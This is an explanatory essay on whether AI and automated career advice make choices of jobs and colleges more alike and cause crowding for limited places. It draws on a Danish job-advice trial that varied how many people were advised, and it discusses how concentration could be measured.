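The researchers also randomly varied the share of job seekers in each region who got advice. In regions where fewer than half got it, seeing either the job counts or the suggestions raised people's working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the next year. In regions where more than three-quarters got it, the people who saw it did no better than the comparison group. The average effect across all regions looked small, so a simpler trial might have made the advice look ineffective.

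Records of job applications suggest that crowding caused the difference. Where most job seekers got advice, those who followed it applied to occupations where they faced more competition from others given the same advice. Job seekers without advice were no worse off and may have benefited slightly, perhaps because some of their competitors had applied elsewhere.

Personalizing the advice didn't prevent crowding, because people with similar backgrounds got similar suggestions. A chatbot that tailors its advice to each unemployed accountant could still send them all to the same few employers.

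The Danish website didn't use a chatbot, so its thresholds of one half and three-quarters won't carry over directly to AI. Chatbot users are spread over several models and ask questions in their own words, which should reduce crowding. But a chatbot can name a particular employer or degree program, which has far fewer places than a whole occupation. Chinese university admissions may be the clearest case to watch, since places are fixed and experts already worry about similar lists.

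Crowding is only a problem when places are limited. Millions more people can buy a diversified fund without keeping anyone else out, but a nursing program with 60 places can't admit more than 60 people, however many apply.

An advisor that keeps track of the advice it has given everyone could steer people toward different choices. The Danish employment service could show different occupations to similar job seekers, or give advice only to those who would gain the most from it. Altmann and colleagues found that suggestions for other occupations mainly helped people searching in fields with poor prospects, while vacancy counts were more useful to people in fields with many openings. Competing AI companies would find it much harder to coordinate like this, because none of them can see what the others' chatbots recommend.

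### How much people's choices vary without AI

Even without AI, people's choices of college and career are limited because they mostly hear about what their relatives, friends and neighbors do. Ngangoue and colleagues point out that people tend to know others like themselves, so the advice they get may just reinforce what their group already does. School counselors also pull students toward colleges like the ones they attended themselves.

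Automated advice can widen the range of jobs people consider. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, by Belot, Kircher and Muller, reports a British trial that gave long-term unemployed people automatic suggestions for other occupations that might suit them. They included more occupations in their searches. Those who used the search tool at least once were also more likely to find a stable job and to reach a set level of earnings. What Works Growth, which reviews evidence on local economic policy, describes another trial of online job advice in which the effects were stronger for people who would otherwise have searched narrowly. Those people got more interviews, but the trial was too small to show whether they found more jobs.

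Searching more widely for work doesn't always help people find it. Altmann and colleagues cite a study by Ben Dhia and others in which encouraging people to use a private job advice website had no effect on employment. They also cite research by van der Klaauw and Vethaak suggesting that people may find fewer jobs when the authorities require them to search more broadly.

Even if AI shows people unfamiliar options, it could still make choices across a country more alike. In a hypothetical country of ten equally sized towns, where all young people follow their parents into the town's only occupation and each town has a different one, the concentration index is 0.10 nationally and 1 within each town. If AI advice spread each town's young people evenly over all ten occupations, the index within towns would fall to 0.10 and the national index wouldn't change. If it instead sent them all into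 software, previously the occupation of only one town, it would introduce young people in the other nine to a career they had never considered, but the national index would rise to 1.

The EAB survey has the same limitation. Many students reported discovering a new college through AI, but their answers can't show whether they discovered many different colleges or mostly the same few.

### Measuring concentration in real decisions

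No published study seems to have measured whether AI advice has made real choices of college, job, home or partner more concentrated. Studies of what models recommend measure only the advice, and Matz and colleagues measured choices of entertainment. The Danish job trial comes closest, because it recorded real applications and showed that advised people competed with one another more. However, it used a much simpler system than a chatbot.

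University records could fill part of this gap. Kohler's Danish trial will record real applications, so researchers could calculate the index for its chatbot and website groups, and also separately for women, men and students from different backgrounds. They would have to be careful about group size, because small groups look more concentrated by chance:

expected index in a sample = true index + (1 − true index) / number of people

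If ten colleges are equally popular, samples of 100 students will have an average index of 0.109, and samples of 1,000 will have an average of 0.101. A survey with 100 AI users and 1,000 non-users could therefore suggest that AI makes choices more alike even if it has no effect.

A trial that randomly assigns individual students would also miss most of the crowding, since a student's chance of getting a place depends on what everyone else's chatbot recommends. To measure crowding, researchers would have to give the advice to a larger share of students in some regions than in others, as Altmann and colleagues did. They can still do this with a new tool that a school system controls, but it is probably too late for chatbots in general.
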